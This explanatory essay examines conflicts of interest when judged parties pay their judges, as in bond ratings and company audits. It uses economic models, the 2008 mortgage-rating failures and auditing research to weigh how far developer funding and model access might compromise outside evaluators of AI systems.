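# Issuer-pays conflicts in credit ratings and financial audits as a precedent for developer-funded AI evaluation

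## What is an issuer-pays conflict, and where does it arise in AI evaluation?

An issuer-pays conflict is a conflict of interest that arises when an organisation gives an opinion for the benefit of outsiders but is paid by the party it judges. The name comes from the bond market. A bond is a loan that investors can trade, and its issuer is the company or government that borrows the money. Since about 1970, issuers have paid credit rating agencies such as Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch to grade their bonds for potential investors. Similarly, a company pays the accounting firm that audits its books. Auditors failed publicly at the energy company Enron, which went bankrupt in 2001, as did rating agencies on the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis.

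The same question now arises in AI evaluation. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic invite outside organisations to test their models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and those organisations often need the developers' money, or at least their cooperation, to do the work. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that both companies were expanding such testing while questions remained about the state of the science and the field's independence.

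### Who judges, who relies and what they get

Credit ratings, financial audits and AI evaluations each involve a party being judged, a judge, and outsiders who rely on the judgment because they cannot easily inspect the matter themselves. For a bond rating, the outsiders are investors. White (2013), in *An Assessment of the Credit Rating Agencies*, points out that large lenders can do their own credit analysis, but small institutions and individuals mostly lack the scale for it. In a financial audit, shareholders and lenders rely on the accounting firm's opinion of accounts that the company's managers drew up. For AI, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, list users, policymakers, investors and insurers as the outsiders.

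BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, a blog post from a firm that audits AI systems, explains that ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work, treats commissioning the work as a separate role. A regulator, another third party, or the party being judged can fill it. An issuer-pays conflict arises when the party being judged commissions the work and pays for it. *Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies* (Bush, 2022) describes this problem in ratings, where the agency does its work for investors but issuers sign the contract and pay.

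A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. S&P's scale runs from AAA, for an extremely strong capacity to pay, down to D, for a borrower in default. Bonds rated BBB− or better count as "investment grade". White notes that S&P's grades reflect the probability of default, while Moody's and Fitch also consider how much lenders would lose if the borrower defaulted. Because a rating is a forecast, a single default does not prove it wrong, and errors become clear only across many bonds, often years later.

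A statutory audit is a legally required check of a company's accounts, and it mostly concerns past finances. An accounting firm examines the records behind the yearly accounts, usually by testing samples, and gives an opinion on whether the accounts present the company's finances fairly under the accounting rules. A clean opinion does not mean the company is well run or its shares are worth buying.

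AI evaluation has no standard product of this kind. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any measurement or analysis of the properties of AI systems and the organisations that run them, and "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true. They report that most outside work so far is evaluation, partly because developers' safety claims are often too vague to verify. An evaluator may measure how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or how often it behaves deceptively, but there is no agreed scale for grading such findings. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, also distinguishes checking how a developer ran its own tests from testing its safety claims afresh by other methods.

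In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of advanced AI agents, corrected the impression that it had audited OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. Its work consisted of informal pilots and research collaborations under non-disclosure agreements. METR had no right to publish its findings, nobody had formally committed to using them in release decisions, and it lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. Readers who are told that an outside group tested a model therefore learn rather little unless they also know what the group could see and whether it was free to publish.

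### Why rating agencies began to charge issuers

Investors originally paid for credit ratings. John Moody published a manual of ratings of American railroad bonds in 1909 and sold it to bond investors, and the firms that became S&P and Fitch also began selling ratings to investors over the next fifteen years or so. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, the agencies began charging issuers instead and giving the ratings to the public for free. White, who tells this history, says nobody has thoroughly explored the reasons for this change, so the usual explanations are partly inference.

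Copying is the best known of them. A rating is only a few letters long, and one subscriber can pass it to others at almost no cost. White notes that high-speed photocopiers were coming into wide use in the late 1960s, and that news reports of the time described agencies struggling to raise enough revenue from investors. Bush adds that an investor could benefit without seeing a manual, because trades by those who had read it moved bond prices, which anyone could see. Economists call this free riding. Cole and Cooley (2023), in *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, find in a formal model that payment by investors is efficient if the market can overcome free riding, and that otherwise too little information is produced.

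Issuers could also supply private information. According to Bush, ratings before 1970 did no better than other measures of credit risk, because everyone worked from the same public documents. An issuer that hires an agency can show it internal figures, which the agency can use in the rating without publishing them. Investors benefit, but the agency depends on the issuer for information as well as its fee. It is less clear whether agencies switched to charging issuers in order to get better information or discovered this benefit afterwards.

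Issuers had good reason to pay for ratings. From 1936, US regulators let banks buy only investment-grade bonds, and in the following decades state insurance regulators wrote ratings into their own rules. A bond without a rating therefore lost a large group of possible buyers. The fees were small by comparison, with Bush citing an estimate of roughly one billion dollars on several trillion dollars of rated bonds.

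When S&P began charging municipal issuers in 1968, the New York Times reported that S&P vice president Brenton Harries was asked whether the fees might create a conflict of interest, and he said they would not. Over the next few years, Moody's charged issuers for corporate ratings while S&P continued to charge investors until June 1974, so the effects of the two payment models can be compared. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh (2013), in *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?*, summarise a study of this period by Jiang and colleagues. It found that Moody's grades were systematically higher than S&P's from 1971 until S&P switched, and that S&P's essentially matched them over the next three years. This is fairly good evidence that the choice of payer affects the grade, but it doesn't show which agency's grades were more accurate before the switch, since S&P may also have learned more about issuers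 once they became its clients.

### Why companies pay for their own audits

The free-rider problem is also much of the reason companies pay for their own audits. Shareholders need to know whether managers report honestly, but when there are thousands of them, hardly any own enough to justify paying for an audit that the others would get free. If the company pays, every shareholder bears the cost in proportion to their holding. An auditor also has to work inside the company, with access to ledgers, contracts and staff that outsiders cannot reach. Many companies bought audits before the law required them, because lenders and investors are wary of unchecked figures.

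On this view, shareholders are paying for their own protection, so there is no conflict. But a company acts through its managers. If they choose the auditor and negotiate the fee, the people whose figures are being audited control the money, even though it belongs to the shareholders the audit should protect.

### Three pressures on a judge

The conflict comes from powers that usually accompany payment, such as choosing the evaluator, dismissing them or changing their fee. An evaluator on a fixed fee whom the client could neither choose nor dismiss would have little to gain from leniency, even if the client paid.

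In an issuer-pays system, the client chooses its evaluator. White describes how an issuer could threaten to take its business to another agency unless it got the rating it wanted. An issuer can also ask several agencies for an opinion and use only the most favourable. This practice, known as ratings shopping, distorts the result even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies make independent mistakes, and each is equally likely to grade a bond one notch too low, correctly, or one notch too high. An issuer that sees all three grades and publishes the highest will, on average, publish a grade two-thirds of a notch too high.

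The client can decline to renew. Companies reappoint their auditors regularly, and issuers come back with new bonds, so a harsh opinion today may cost the judge income later. The client doesn't have to make a threat, as long as the judge can foresee the loss. The pressure grows with the client's share of the judge's revenue and with how easily the client could find a replacement.

The client can also buy other services from the firm that evaluates it. Accounting firms sell tax advice and consulting, and rating agencies sell ancillary services, which Bush counts among the reasons agencies face worse conflicts than other financial gatekeepers. These sales raise the amount at stake. They also let the client reward or punish the firm less visibly, because cutting a consulting contract attracts less attention than dismissing an auditor.

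White notes that an agency might also pressure an issuer into paying for a rating by threatening to give it an unfavourable one that it never requested.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

An issuer-pays conflict does not establish that a particular evaluator is biased. White finds no noticeable incidents in the 1980s and 1990s of rating agencies giving in to issuers who wanted a better rating, and the agencies were known then for being tough.

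Auditing distinguishes bias from the incentives that might cause it. Independence in fact means that the auditor is free of bias, and independence in appearance means that the auditor has no ties that would lead a reasonable observer to suspect it. An auditor who owns shares in a client might still be scrupulous, and one with no ties might still favor the client to avoid confrontation. Rules deal mostly with appearance because records can show shareholdings, family relationships and fees, but not a state of mind. Appearance also matters because outsiders will not use an opinion they distrust, however careful the work behind it. Bush cites *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.*, a 1984 US Supreme Court decision, which held that an auditor must keep total independence from the client and owes complete fidelity to the public trust.

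METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a shared research centre that also hosts some AI lab staff. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) praises this candour but argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under rules like those for accountants, which would generally treat an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit as conflicted. Such ties can make an evaluator appear conflicted without being evidence that a friendship has changed a finding, though a reader outside that circle can't easily rule it out.

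### Payment in access and computing power

Weil (2026), a law professor, compares AI certifiers to credit rating agencies in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Under several legislative proposals, governments would license private organisations to certify AI developers, and developers would typically choose and pay their certifier. Weil expects certifiers that need repeat business to be lenient, and developers that shop around to find a lenient one. Weil thinks customers may not correct this, because much of the harm from advanced AI would fall on people who never bought or used the product.

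The parallel fits those proposals better than it fits many of today's evaluators, which Brundage and colleagues describe as funded by a mix of philanthropy and payments from developers. METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, but it does accept access to their models and "significant free tokens". Tokens are the small units of text that a model processes. Developers normally charge for them, so free tokens amount to a gift of computing power. METR uses them for research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so the benefit goes beyond covering the cost of any one test.

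Access can carry the same pressures as a fee. A developer decides whom to admit to an unreleased model and whether to invite them back. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may therefore feel implicit pressure to avoid findings or disclosures that could jeopardise their access to future models. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside developers, asks that they accept no payment "or other reward" that depends on their findings. Such a ban can cover access promised in return for favourable findings, but it is harder to apply when an evaluator merely expects that access. Bak-Coleman (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, arguing that AEF-1, the forum's standard for independent evaluations, cannot address the use of future access to influence current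 work.

Access is harder for an evaluator to replace than money. An evaluator that turns down a developer's fee can look for a donor, although Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes philanthropic support as unpredictable and insufficient. Only the developer can grant access to an unreleased model. An auditor whose client withholds records can refuse to give a clean opinion, which the client needs by law. AI developers, by contrast, mostly take part in evaluations voluntarily and have considerable say over the terms. For example, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

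## Why might reputation fail to keep a paid judge honest?

Rating agencies and audit firms have a standard answer to the charge that clients' money corrupts them, which is that they sell trust, so flattering clients would ruin their business. If investors learned that an agency gave AAA to anyone who paid, they would ignore its grades. The grades would no longer lower an issuer's borrowing costs, so issuers would have no reason to buy them. Jeon and Lovo (2013), in *Credit Rating Industry*, describe this as the traditional view of the agencies, and note that reputation keeps an agency honest only if it is worth more than the agency could gain from false certification.

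### When flattery pays

A judge who cares only about profit will inflate an opinion when the extra income exceeds the future profit the judge would lose if caught, multiplied by the chance of being caught.

Reputation may fail to keep a paid judge honest when a few clients account for most of its business. Suppose two judges each have a business worth $500 million, measured as the present value of all future profits. One has 500 clients worth $1 million each, and the other has five worth $100 million each. In both cases, one client threatens to leave unless it gets a better opinion than it deserves. If there is a 5% chance that outsiders discover the favour, and discovery would destroy the whole business, the expected cost of giving in is 5% of $500 million, or $25 million. The judge with 500 clients should refuse, because it would be risking that amount to save only $1 million. The judge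 with five clients would save $100 million, so it has a strong financial reason to give in.

The size of the business cancels out of this calculation. Flattery is profitable whenever the client's share of the business is larger than the chance of detection, so the judge with five clients stays honest only if that chance is above 20%. If discovery would cost the judge only half the business, perhaps because the law requires clients to buy an opinion from somebody and there are few other sellers, a client needs only half as large a share to be worth flattering. At a 5% chance of detection, that would be any client with more than 2.5% of the business.

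Having many small clients protects a judge only if they don't all want the same thing. If all 500 clients would move to a more lenient competitor, a judge that refuses to flatter them is certain to lose its whole business, whereas one that gives in loses it only if somebody finds out.

Some of the markets rating agencies serve are quite concentrated. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, cite a US Securities and Exchange Commission finding that 12 arrangers, the banks that put the deals together, accounted for 80% of a sample of subprime mortgage securities. On average, each arranger accounted for nearly 7% of the sample, but a smaller share of an agency's total income.

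The partner who signs an audit opinion may have a stronger incentive than the firm to keep the client. A large firm may have hundreds of clients and can survive the loss of almost any of them. Some researchers have argued that large firms should resist pressure better for this reason, but *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls the research inconclusive. The paper points out that an individual partner may have only a few clients, and that the partner's career can depend heavily on one of them.

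The chance of detection also differs between products. *Believe Only What You See*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, argues that investors can check bond ratings against results but effectively cannot check ratings of structured finance (securities built from pools of loans), which is newer and more complex. If that is right, an agency paid the same way for both should be accurate on ordinary bonds and lax on structured products. The condition also implies that agencies will be more lenient towards large clients than small ones.

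### Trusting investors and booms

Bolton and colleagues build the condition into a model of the ratings market. Investments are equally likely to be good or bad, and only bad ones can default. The agency sets a fee, receives an imperfect private signal about the investment and proposes a grade, which the issuer sees before deciding whether to buy it. No issuer pays for a bad grade, so the agency earns its fee only when it proposes a good one. If it proposes a good grade despite a bad signal and the investment defaults, investors realise it lied and ignore it from then on.

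Some investors in the model understand the agency's incentives. Others take its grades at face value, perhaps because they manage other people's money and have little stake in the result, or because regulation restricts them to highly rated bonds. Inflated grades are profitable because of these trusting investors. The more of them there are, the more an issuer can earn from an overrated bond, and the more it will pay for the grade.

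Bolton and colleagues therefore expect agencies to inflate ratings more in booms. When few borrowers default, investors have less reason to check ratings themselves, and a bad bond is less likely to default and expose the agency. In the example above, if the chance of detection falls from 5% to 1%, inflating the rating of a client with 2% of the business becomes worthwhile. The model also predicts better treatment for issuers that bring large deals or return often.

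The model takes the value of a good reputation as given and assumes that investors can tell after a default whether the agency lied or was merely wrong. In practice that is hard to tell, so the second assumption overstates how well reputation disciplines agencies. Even so, agencies in the model sometimes inflate ratings. In *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, Bar-Isaac and Shapiro let the value of reputation change with the economy. They also find that ratings are less accurate in booms, although the effect can weaken when economic conditions tend to persist.

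### Using up a good reputation

*Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) models a rating agency that may be committed to telling the truth or may inflate grades when that pays better. The public doesn't know which, and the agency's reputation is the probability, based on its record, that the public assigns to its being truthful. As Jeon and Lovo explain, a project with a low grade does not go ahead in this model and so brings no fee, while a better reputation lets the agency charge more for a high grade. An opportunistic agency can therefore do well by grading accurately until people trust it, then selling inflated grades at a high price. Bolton and colleagues describe the result as a reputation cycle.

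Mathis and colleagues conclude that reputation keeps a rating agency honest only when a large part of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. Once complex products become a major source of income, the agency is lax some of the time, and it always inflates its ratings when its reputation is good enough.

This makes a clean record less reassuring than it looks. The model would predict the agencies' reputation for toughness in the 1980s and 1990s as the prelude to a wave of inflated ratings, but honest agencies would have had the same reputation. A better test is whether an agency's standards slipped as complex products came to make up more of its income. The model covers only a single agency, so it can't predict how competitors would respond.

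Wanting a good reputation can itself distort a judge's decisions. Jeon and Lovo describe a model in which an agency that is unsure of its own information gives the grade everyone already expects, because that grade is the most likely to look right later. In another model, a newcomer that must establish itself within a limited time can't credibly commit to truthful grades, and the public never learns how good its information is.

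In Cole and Cooley's model in *Rating Agencies*, reputation keeps ratings sound even though issuers pay, and they put more of the blame on regulators for relying on ratings. Jeon and Lovo discuss a related argument, that agencies sell "regulatory licences". Rules like the one that limits banks to investment-grade bonds make a grade valuable whether or not anyone believes it. An agency that loses investors' trust then keeps much of its income, so the future profit at risk in the inflation condition is small. On this account, distortions should cluster where a grade has legal consequences, such as at the boundary of investment grade. Jeon and Lovo think there is some truth in both views. The two are compatible, since an agency whose income is protected by rules loses less by pleasing the issuers who pay it.

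### Too little effort

A paid judge may also fail by not working hard enough. In Kashyap and Kovrijnykh's main model, the agency never lies, but it can learn about a project only through effort, and nobody else can see how much effort it makes. The way to motivate the agency is to pay it more when its grade matches how the project turns out. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh interpret this kind of pay as the reward for a reputation for accuracy.

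In one model of credit ratings, the agency works less and makes larger errors when the firm seeking money orders the rating than when investors do. But investors also order ratings when the information is not worth its cost. Either arrangement can therefore be better overall, depending on what people believed about the project beforehand. Competition makes ratings less accurate because it lowers fees, which leads agencies to put in less effort. Ratings are also worse for new kinds of securities, which are harder to assess.

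The model may explain why agencies are slow to correct themselves. Paying an agency nothing after a mistake gives it the strongest incentive to get the first grade right, but no reason to work on a revised grade. Even under the best compromise, the agency is paid too little for revisions, so it is slow to acknowledge its error.

Kashyap and Kovrijnykh leave out ratings shopping, and they assume that the firm knows no more about its project than anyone else. The mechanism they study, lack of effort, makes grades less informative and can cause errors in either direction, while flattery makes grades too high. Poor predictions of default therefore do not by themselves show that an agency was trying to please its clients.

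Issuer payment may also have a benefit. Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026), in *The Design and Business Models of Financial Ratings*, model an agency that can measure both a firm's underlying condition and its managers' effort. Investors who trade on the rating want to know only about the underlying condition. Managers want the rating to reflect their effort as well, because their effort then raises the price at which they can sell their shares. An issuer-paid rating therefore gives managers a reason to work harder. In a version of the model for credit ratings, an issuer-paid rating makes the cost of refinancing depend on what managers do, an incentive that would disappear if the law required investors to pay. If they are right, the choice of payer changes what a rating measures as well as how generous it is, so a gap between investor-paid and issuer-paid ratings does not by itself prove bias.

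### Shopping among honest judges

Ratings shopping can happen even when agencies are honest and diligent. In the model in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009), an agency privately shows the issuer a preliminary grade, called a "shadow rating", and publishes it only if the issuer pays. Each shadow rating is correct on average.

Suppose an issuer shops between two agencies and keeps the higher grade. Each agency is right on average, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, so about two-thirds of errors are smaller than σ. The higher grade equals the average of the two plus half the gap between them. That average is unbiased, so shopping creates an upward bias of half the expected gap. The expected gap is 2σ/√π, or about 1.13σ, which makes the bias about 0.56σ. The bias is about 0.85σ with three agencies and about 1.54σ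 with ten.

If σ is only a tenth of a notch, the best of three grades is on average less than a tenth of a notch too high, which hardly matters. The bias also shrinks when agencies use similar data and methods and so make similar mistakes. If the errors of two agencies have a correlation of 0.75, the bias halves to about 0.28σ, but a second opinion is then less useful as a check.

Skreta and Veldkamp use asset complexity to explain why issuers could pay for ratings from the 1970s onwards without bias becoming a serious concern until much later. Agencies largely agree about simple bonds, so an issuer gains little by hiding a grade. Publishing a second grade also makes investors less uncertain and so willing to pay more. When assets become complex enough for agencies to disagree, hiding the lower grade can be worth more than the added certainty. An issuer that plans to publish only the best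 grade may even prefer a more complex asset, because it gives a wider range of grades to choose from. But investors largely ignore ratings of assets so complex that the grades are mostly noise, which limits how much an issuer can gain from complexity.

The argument depends on investors not correcting for the selection. To correct a published grade, an investor would have to know how many agencies the issuer had asked and how much agencies disagree about that kind of asset. If the grade was the better of two, for example, the investor could subtract 0.56σ from it. If investors fully understood the practice, they would treat a missing grade as bad news, and issuers would have to publish every grade. Skreta and Veldkamp reply that investors had learned to trust ratings when most assets were simple, and could not have noticed at once that assets had become more complex. That is plausible for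 a new market, but less so once investors have seen many complex assets succeed or fail.

If issuers shop for ratings, the bias should grow with the number of agencies and with how much they disagree. It should also disappear when all the shadow ratings are counted, including the unpublished ones, whereas flattery would inflate those too. In Bolton and colleagues' model, making issuers pay before they see the rating removes the agency's reason to inflate it but does not stop shopping. Stopping shopping requires publishing every rating an issuer has asked for. The same bias would arise if an AI developer commissioned several evaluations and released only the most reassuring one, even if every evaluator were honest.

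### Bias without intent

Moore and colleagues think that deliberate corruption is the exception among auditors. They describe a process they call moral seduction, in which pressures build up gradually and most professionals never notice their conclusions shifting towards what the client wants. Models of ratings inflation, by contrast, usually assume that the judge knows the right answer and decides whether to give it.

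Someone with a stake in a conclusion tends to look for support for it and to examine contrary evidence more critically. Moore and colleagues cite studies in which professionals showed the same biases as laypeople. The way audits work may add to the problem, because the client draws up the accounts and the auditor decides whether they are acceptable. People are more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves.

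Small concessions can also lead to large ones. Moore and colleagues imagine an auditor who lets a client use a barely permissible accounting method. A year later the client goes slightly further, and the auditor allows it, partly to justify the earlier decision. In the third year the auditor accepts a clear violation, hoping the client will fix it before the next audit, and by the fourth they are both covering up what they have done. At each stage, objecting would bring an immediate and certain loss, such as a lost client or an angry colleague, while the penalty for going along is distant and may never come, and people tend to risk a larger loss to avoid a certain one.

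The reputation defence relies on the judge weighing the gain from an overly favourable judgement against the risk to its reputation. An auditor who sincerely but wrongly believes that the client's accounts are acceptable sees no such risk, so a heavier penalty may change little.

The best evidence for sincere bias comes from experiments. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) found that affiliation with an interested party influenced people's private judgments as well as their public statements, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. The private and public judgments were consistent, which suggests that the participants believed what they said. However, participants in an experiment do not have the training, colleagues and legal duties of a working auditor. Moore and colleagues also acknowledged in 2006 that there was only indirect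 evidence on whether clients' power to hire and fire auditors makes audits worse.

At SEC hearings in 2000, commissioners looked for an email or memo that would prove deliberate bias, and the accounting industry replied that there was no evidence of consulting work tainting a single audit. Moore and colleagues warned against expecting such proof, since there may be no such memo if the bias is unconscious. They compare proving bias in one audit to proving that smoking caused a particular smoker's cancer. This is a fair point, but it also means that no single case can refute their theory, so the evidence has to come from comparing many audits.

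The accounting scholar Nelson wanted more data before any further reform. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (2006) that doing nothing was riskier than reform.

Such comparisons could test whether an auditor's bias is unintended. Unintended bias should be strongest where the accounting rules leave the most room for judgment, and it should appear in the auditor's private working papers as well as in the signed opinion. An auditor who knowingly gave in to a client would be more likely to have recorded doubts in those papers that the opinion left out.

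## How much did issuer fees contribute to the failed mortgage ratings of 2008?

In mid-2007, Moody's and S&P began downgrading hundreds, then thousands, of securities backed by American home loans. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations wrote in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011) that the downgrades shocked the markets and set off sales of securities that had lost their investment-grade status. Efing and Hau (2015) note in *Structured debt ratings* that some securities fell by as many as ten notches, enough to take a bond from AAA to just below investment grade.

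Banks paid for the mortgage ratings and companies paid for ratings of their ordinary bonds, but the corporate bond ratings held up much better. This suggests that the fees, which many people blamed, were not the only cause of the failed mortgage ratings.

### From home loans to AAA securities

Banks turned mortgages into bonds by pooling thousands of home loans and selling securities backed by the homeowners' payments. They divided the securities into layers called tranches. The top tranche had first claim on the payments, and the bottom tranche took the first losses.

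Suppose a $1 billion pool supports a top tranche of $800 million, middle tranches of $150 million and a bottom tranche of $50 million. If defaults cost $70 million, investors in the bottom tranche lose everything and those in the middle lose $20 million. Investors in the top tranche lose nothing unless losses exceed $200 million. A rating agency's estimate of how bad losses could get therefore determined how much of the pool it would rate AAA. Banks wanted that share to be as large as possible, because investors accept a lower interest rate on safer securities.

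The lower tranches were harder to sell, so banks used collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which bought these tranches from many mortgage securities, pooled them and issued new tranches. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, explains in *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of its 2011 report, that agencies rated most of a typical CDO AAA even though it held mainly lower-rated tranches. They reasoned that the mortgage securities were unlikely to fail at the same time. In a staff report, *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, the Commission found that Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities and $736 billion of CDOs between 2000 and 2007.

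The agencies' reasoning depends heavily on correlation, the tendency of securities to fail together. For example, a CDO might hold 100 equal tranches, each with a 5% chance of failing, and its AAA investors might lose money only if at least 20 fail. The chance of a loss is then about one in ten million if the tranches fail independently, but one in twenty if they all fail together or not at all. The agencies had little data on how risky mortgages perform when house prices fall, so they had to assume a correlation.

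### How banks previewed their ratings

Griffin and Tang (2009) describe the rating process in a draft of *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* The bank arranging a CDO had free access to the agency's rating software, so it often knew the likely result before it asked for a rating. At that stage it could still change each tranche's size, interest rate and payment priority. The bank sent its proposal to a business manager at one or more agencies, who passed it to an analytical manager. If the agency took the job, its analysts assessed the assets, often before the bank had finished choosing them, and discussed their assumptions with the bank. If they could not agree, the bank could pay a small fee to break the contract and perhaps use another agency.

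CDO prospectuses typically made the sale conditional on a particular grade from a named agency. An agency that refused the grade could hold up the whole deal, but it stood to lose most of its fee. Efing and Hau quote the SEC's finding that an agency usually earned its fee only if it issued the rating.

A bank can honestly adjust a deal to fit an agency's method. If it learns that its AAA tranche is too large, it can shrink the tranche, which makes it safer. But the bank can also look for assets whose risk the agency's model underestimates, because they pay more interest without lowering the rating. The finished deals then contain more of the assets that the model gets wrong, even if the analysts follow every rule.

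A few banks dominated the business of arranging CDOs, so a rating agency that turned one of them down put many later fees at risk. Merrill Lynch, Goldman Sachs and Citigroup arranged a large share of all CDOs, and Deutsche Bank and UBS were also major participants. A few banks dominated partly because the business took a lot of capital and a large sales force. According to the Commission, the bank usually held the mortgage securities for six to nine months while it assembled a deal, and bore the risk that they would lose value.

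Few buyers checked the agencies' work. Insurance companies had once bought mortgage securities after specialist bond insurers analysed them, but CDO managers bid up prices and drove the traditional investors out. The managers earned fees on the value of the assets they held, and many relied on the ratings. Wing Chau, a CDO manager, told the Commission that the stability of the ratings had lulled investors, including Chau, into a sense of comfort.

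### What the official inquiries found

The official inquiries all blamed the agencies, but for somewhat different reasons. As Kashyap and Kovrijnykh point out, the Senate subcommittee stressed inadequate staffing, while the Commission stressed the issuer-pays model. The US Department of Justice, which sued S&P in 2013, stressed the company's desire for revenue and market share.

The Senate subcommittee called the payment conflict "one significant cause" of the inaccurate ratings. It also listed pressure from investment banks, the pursuit of market share, inaccurate models, too few resources, and regulations that encouraged investors to seek high ratings.

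Some of the documents show that commercial concerns reached the analysts. In 2007, a Moody's analyst told a Merrill Lynch banker that the agency could not finalise a rating until they had resolved the "fee issue", according to a Financial Times report that Tax Research UK quotes in *Senate inquiry faults ratings agencies*. Truthout reported in *Big Profits Drove Faulty Ratings at Moody's, S&P* that analysts faced threats of dismissal if they lost lucrative business. Efing and Hau quote an S&P memo from July 2004 that gave client relationship managers a role in discussing rating criteria. The argument over the fee may have been only about getting paid. The memo is probably more important, because a change in criteria affects every later deal.

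S&P's president, Deven Sharma, told Congress in October 2008 that the SEC had found no evidence of the agency compromising its standards to please issuers. Griffin and Tang think he was right in that the SEC had examined more than two million emails and found only a few embarrassing ones. In the best-known email, an analyst complained that the agency's model missed half of a deal's risk, and joked that the agency would rate a deal even if cows had structured it. Such emails show that some analysts had doubts, but not how much the agency raised ratings to please issuers.

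### Measuring the effect on ratings

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) is still the most direct test of whether ratings depend on who pays. It compares S&P's and Moody's ratings around 1974. In a 2011 summary of the work, the researchers estimated that S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category after it began charging issuers, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. The higher ratings reduced the interest rate by roughly 10 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), an average saving of $51,000 a year at 1974 prices.

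S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade. This makes it less likely that the ratings rose simply because S&P had learned more about its new clients, although private information may also matter more for weaker borrowers.

Competition for paying clients can itself raise ratings. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied the growth of Fitch, whose share of corporate bond ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others. Where its share rose by one standard deviation, or about 14 percentage points, Moody's and S&P raised their ratings by the equivalent of one notch for about one firm in five, or about one in nine after adjusting for differences between firms.

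The ratings also became less informative. In one analysis, firms below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as investment-grade firms where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where its share was high. Accounting figures predicted default equally well in both settings, which suggests that defaults had not become harder to predict. Ratings shopping can't easily explain the result, because Moody's and S&P rate almost every public corporate bond in the United States whether or not the issuer pays. Becker and Milbourn think competition reduced the future profits that had made a good reputation worth protecting. They warn that their findings have limited bearing on the crisis, since Fitch was already well established in structured products.

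Griffin and Tang studied 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, using data from one of the three major agencies. They compared the share of each deal that the agency rated AAA with the share that its own model would have rated AAA. In the 2009 draft, the actual share was larger in 84% of deals, and the average difference was 12.1 percentage points. For the 20% of deals that did worst under the model, the agency raised the AAA share from 42.6% to 69.4%. For the 20% that did best, it left the share almost unchanged at about 85%. The version published in 2012 reports the same pattern.

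Griffin and Tang could not explain the analysts' adjustments to the model's results by the manager's experience, insurance or other protection for investors. Deals with larger adjustments also suffered more downgrades later. If analysts had been adding sound information that the model lacked, those deals should not have done worse.

The agency also failed to apply its published limit on the default risk of a AAA security. Only 1.4% of the AAA tranches from before April 2007 met it, and most of the rest met only the looser limit for AA. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had followed both its model and its limits, the AAA tranches would have received an average rating of BBB, eight notches lower.

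None of this directly measures the effect of fees. Griffin and Tang (2011), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, came closer to testing the motive by comparing two departments of the same agency that had different financial incentives. The department that rated new CDOs made more favourable assumptions than the one that monitored them afterwards. CDOs that had benefited from more favourable assumptions were also more likely to be downgraded. The departments may have differed in other ways, but an agency-wide failure to understand CDOs would not explain the gap between them.

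Efing and Hau tested whether agencies favoured their larger clients. They turned the ratings of all the tranches in a deal into a single number, the extra interest investors normally demanded for securities with those ratings. They also measured how much mortgage- and asset-backed business the issuer gave the agency in the surrounding 12 months. Many issuers used more than one agency, so Efing and Hau could compare how different agencies treated the same issuer. For example, Bank of America gave S&P 76% more of this business than it gave Fitch between 1999 and 2011.

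An agency that received one standard deviation more business from an issuer gave that issuer's deals ratings that implied a 41% smaller interest premium, or about 4 basis points on an average deal. The effect was larger for complex deals and in the boom years of 2004 to 2006, as theories of ratings inflation predict, and it appeared at all three agencies. However, 620 of the 672 deals were European. The comparison also can't detect inflation that benefited every client equally, and some issuers may have given more business to an agency because its methods already suited their deals.

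In *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) found that AAA tranches with ratings from both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those with a rating from only one of them. If issuers had merely been choosing between honest opinions, the tranches with two ratings should have been safer. The finding suggests that the agencies also relaxed their standards to win business.

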